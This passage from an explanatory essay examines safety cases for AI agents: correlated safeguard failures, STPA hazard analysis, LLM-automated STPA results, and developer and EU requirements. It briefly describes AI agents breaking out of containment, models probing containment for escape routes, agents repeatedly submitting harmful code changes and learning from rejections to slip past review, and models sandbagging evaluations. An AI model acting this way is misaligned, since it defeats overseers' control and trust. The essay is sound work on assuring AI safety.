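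RobotCorp's case has the same weakness. The argument for its code review assumes that the checks don't fail for the same reason, and Barrett and colleagues list the possibility that they do as an open defeater of high severity. They note that checking tools may share blind spots if the coding agent helped write those tools. An agent that helps describe its own environment creates a similar problem, because a route it overlooks or conceals will be missing from both its work and the map.

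To see how much independence matters, suppose the agent submits one harmful change, the code review has a 1 in 200 chance of missing it, and the robot's physical limits have a 1 in 200 chance of failing to contain it. If these failures are independent, the chance of harm is 1/200 × 1/200, or the permitted 1 in 40,000. But suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the engineers have misjudged how much force is dangerous, a mistake that would make both safeguards useless. The chance of harm is then at least 1 in 1,000, or 40 times the limit.

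The risk also grows with the number of attempts. If the review misses 1 in 200 harmful changes, its mistakes are independent, and an agent submits 100 such changes, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. An agent that learns from rejected changes could succeed more often. Barrett and colleagues plan to imitate this by telling human testers what the tools rejected and letting them try again.

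RobotCorp couldn't check its top claim by waiting for accidents. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of harm in a three-month period is below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 such periods without harm, which would take one company 7,500 years. It has to estimate the chance from smaller measurements instead, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how those measurements combine.

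Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical limit for this reason, saying that connecting test results to one would suggest more precision than anybody can currently achieve. Barrett and colleagues accept a related criticism, listing among their open defeaters that they haven't explained where the 1 in 10,000 target comes from. Numbers can still help with planning. With a limit of 1 in 40,000, RobotCorp can see that a review process missing 1 in 200 harmful changes won't be enough without strong physical safeguards.

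### Expert lists and systematic hazard analysis

Brainstorming finds only the pathways that somebody thinks of. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a more systematic method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for complex systems such as aircraft. It starts from the observation that accidents often happen when every component works as designed but the components interact dangerously.

Analysts using STPA first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back. For each instruction, or *control action*, they ask whether it could be dangerous in four ways. Here are the questions for one control action in the office, a person's approval of a draft:

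| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | an urgent warning to a client waits for approval all weekend |
| Someone takes it when they shouldn't | a person approves a draft that contains confidential text |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | a person approves the draft before the assistant adds the attachment |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | the mail server accepts one approval for every later version |

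The last two rows describe leaks that an analyst might miss by asking only whether a person had approved the message. To cover these leaks, the analyst needs to add facts to the map, such as which version of the message the person approved. A planner can then search for routes that use those facts. STPA and route-finding are complementary because STPA helps people decide what belongs in the description and which outcomes are unsafe, while a planner works out whether long combinations of actions can reach those outcomes.

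Doshi and colleagues used STPA in this way to find rules for their calendar agent before they searched its possible steps. The rules sort movements of data into four groups: those that are always forbidden, those that are compulsory, those that need no confirmation, and those that the user must decide on. An operator can therefore match the safeguard to the danger instead of asking users to approve everything, which soon leads them to stop reading the requests. Doshi and colleagues prefer narrow agents partly because nobody can state precise safety requirements for an agent that might have to do anything.

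STPA is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it with language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that creates four empty entries for every control action, one for each way it could be unsafe. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip any of the four for an action on its list.

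However, the model itself freely describes the losses, the hazards and the control structure, and the program creates entries only for what appears in that description. If the model leaves out the colleague who forwards the office assistant's messages, no entry will cover what happens when that colleague forwards the wrong one. The result is complete only for the system that the model described, which is also true of a planner's proof.

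Tetteh and colleagues tested the program by having it analyse its own design. They then counted how many of their safety principles for such tools appeared in the results:

| Models | Principles about the analysis (21) | Principles about managing the tool (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| A weaker pair | 12 | 3 |

A stronger model may therefore produce a much fuller analysis from the same instructions. The figures are rough, because the program identified principles by searching for keywords, and its results agreed only moderately with a language model's judgement (0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Finding principles in a description of a software tool is also a different task from finding every route through an office.

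The published results don't show whether experts or STPA would find more of an agent's routes. A fair test would need a system whose routes are already known. Experts can draw on past accidents and notice slow changes in how people work, while STPA makes them ask about actions they would otherwise take for granted. An operator with the resources for both should have the experts work separately first and then compare the lists. The DeepMind reviewers recommend a similar order for their own work, so that neither the developer's account nor a colleague's limits what each reviewer looks for.

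### What developers and regulators ask for

OpenAI has moved towards requiring safety cases since its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, often while the model uses tools. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it doesn't expect to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power soon. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations.

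OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that the company has introduced safety cases. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Its safeguards differ by stage. It contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse after release.

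The same post says that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. Like AISI's exercise on its research platform, this testing searches for routes out of the real environment, and it could reveal facts that people forgot to write down. It can't show that no route remains. To show that, a safety case would have to connect the safeguards at each stage to the routes they block and argue that the list of routes is complete.

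The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, deals with routes more directly. Developers of the most advanced models have to write scenarios for each *systemic risk*, such as a large-scale cyberattack or a loss of control. They also have to model the pathways by which the risk could lead to harm. The code allows different methods, so a developer can use expert judgement instead of a computed graph.

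Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk modelling helps the company decide how to evaluate a model before deployment. OpenAI (2026) introduced the framework in May to explain how its practices fit the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Using pathways to choose tests is a modest but sensible requirement, because an incomplete list can still lead to better tests and the developer doesn't have to claim that it has found every pathway.

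The code covers the makers of powerful models and very large-scale harm, so it doesn't require an ordinary office to map the routes by which its assistant could leak a contract. Companies like RobotCorp therefore have to decide for themselves how much evidence they need, often without a developer's safety case to build on.

### The case for and against relying on a map

The best argument for a map is that a model can't distort it by recognising a test or by deliberately doing badly to hide a dangerous ability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says that behavioural tests alone can't justify a high-stakes deployment.

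A map also makes criticism more useful, because a critic can point to a missing fact, add it and repeat the search. Critics may find it hard to say exactly what is wrong with a general statement such as "our oversight is effective". The DeepMind reviewers want every safety case to state the conditions that would make it invalid. The map's assumptions supply many of these conditions, so the office would know to re-examine the safety case whenever there is a new tool or shared folder.

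The best argument against relying on a map is that the mathematical proof supports only the search, which is the part of the case least likely to be wrong. It does not show that the description is accurate, so a certificate may make a manager more confident without making the office safer. Barrett and colleagues worry about safety documents that look coherent but that nobody really understands, and a computer-generated graph with millions of states could easily become one.

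Some dangers are also hard to express as a sequence of actions. The DeepMind reviewers describe engineers who gradually give an agent more freedom and check less of its work because the work is good. Eventually nobody understands the software well enough to notice a serious fault. The agent need not have bad intentions or take a forbidden action. An analyst could add the fact "the reviewer no longer reads the changes", but would have to know that this had happened, and it happens too gradually for anyone to record when.

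A supporter of maps could reply that the analyst should assume human review always fails, so that the search finds routes that depend on careless reviewers. For an assistant with four narrow tools, the office may be able to close all of these routes and still have a useful assistant. For a coding agent that can run any command, the same assumption would leave so many routes that the company would have to give up most of the agent's usefulness or rely on its reviewers after all. If it relies on them, the map can show which routes depend on review, but the company will need other evidence, such as trials with planted faults, to show how often the reviewers catch mistakes.
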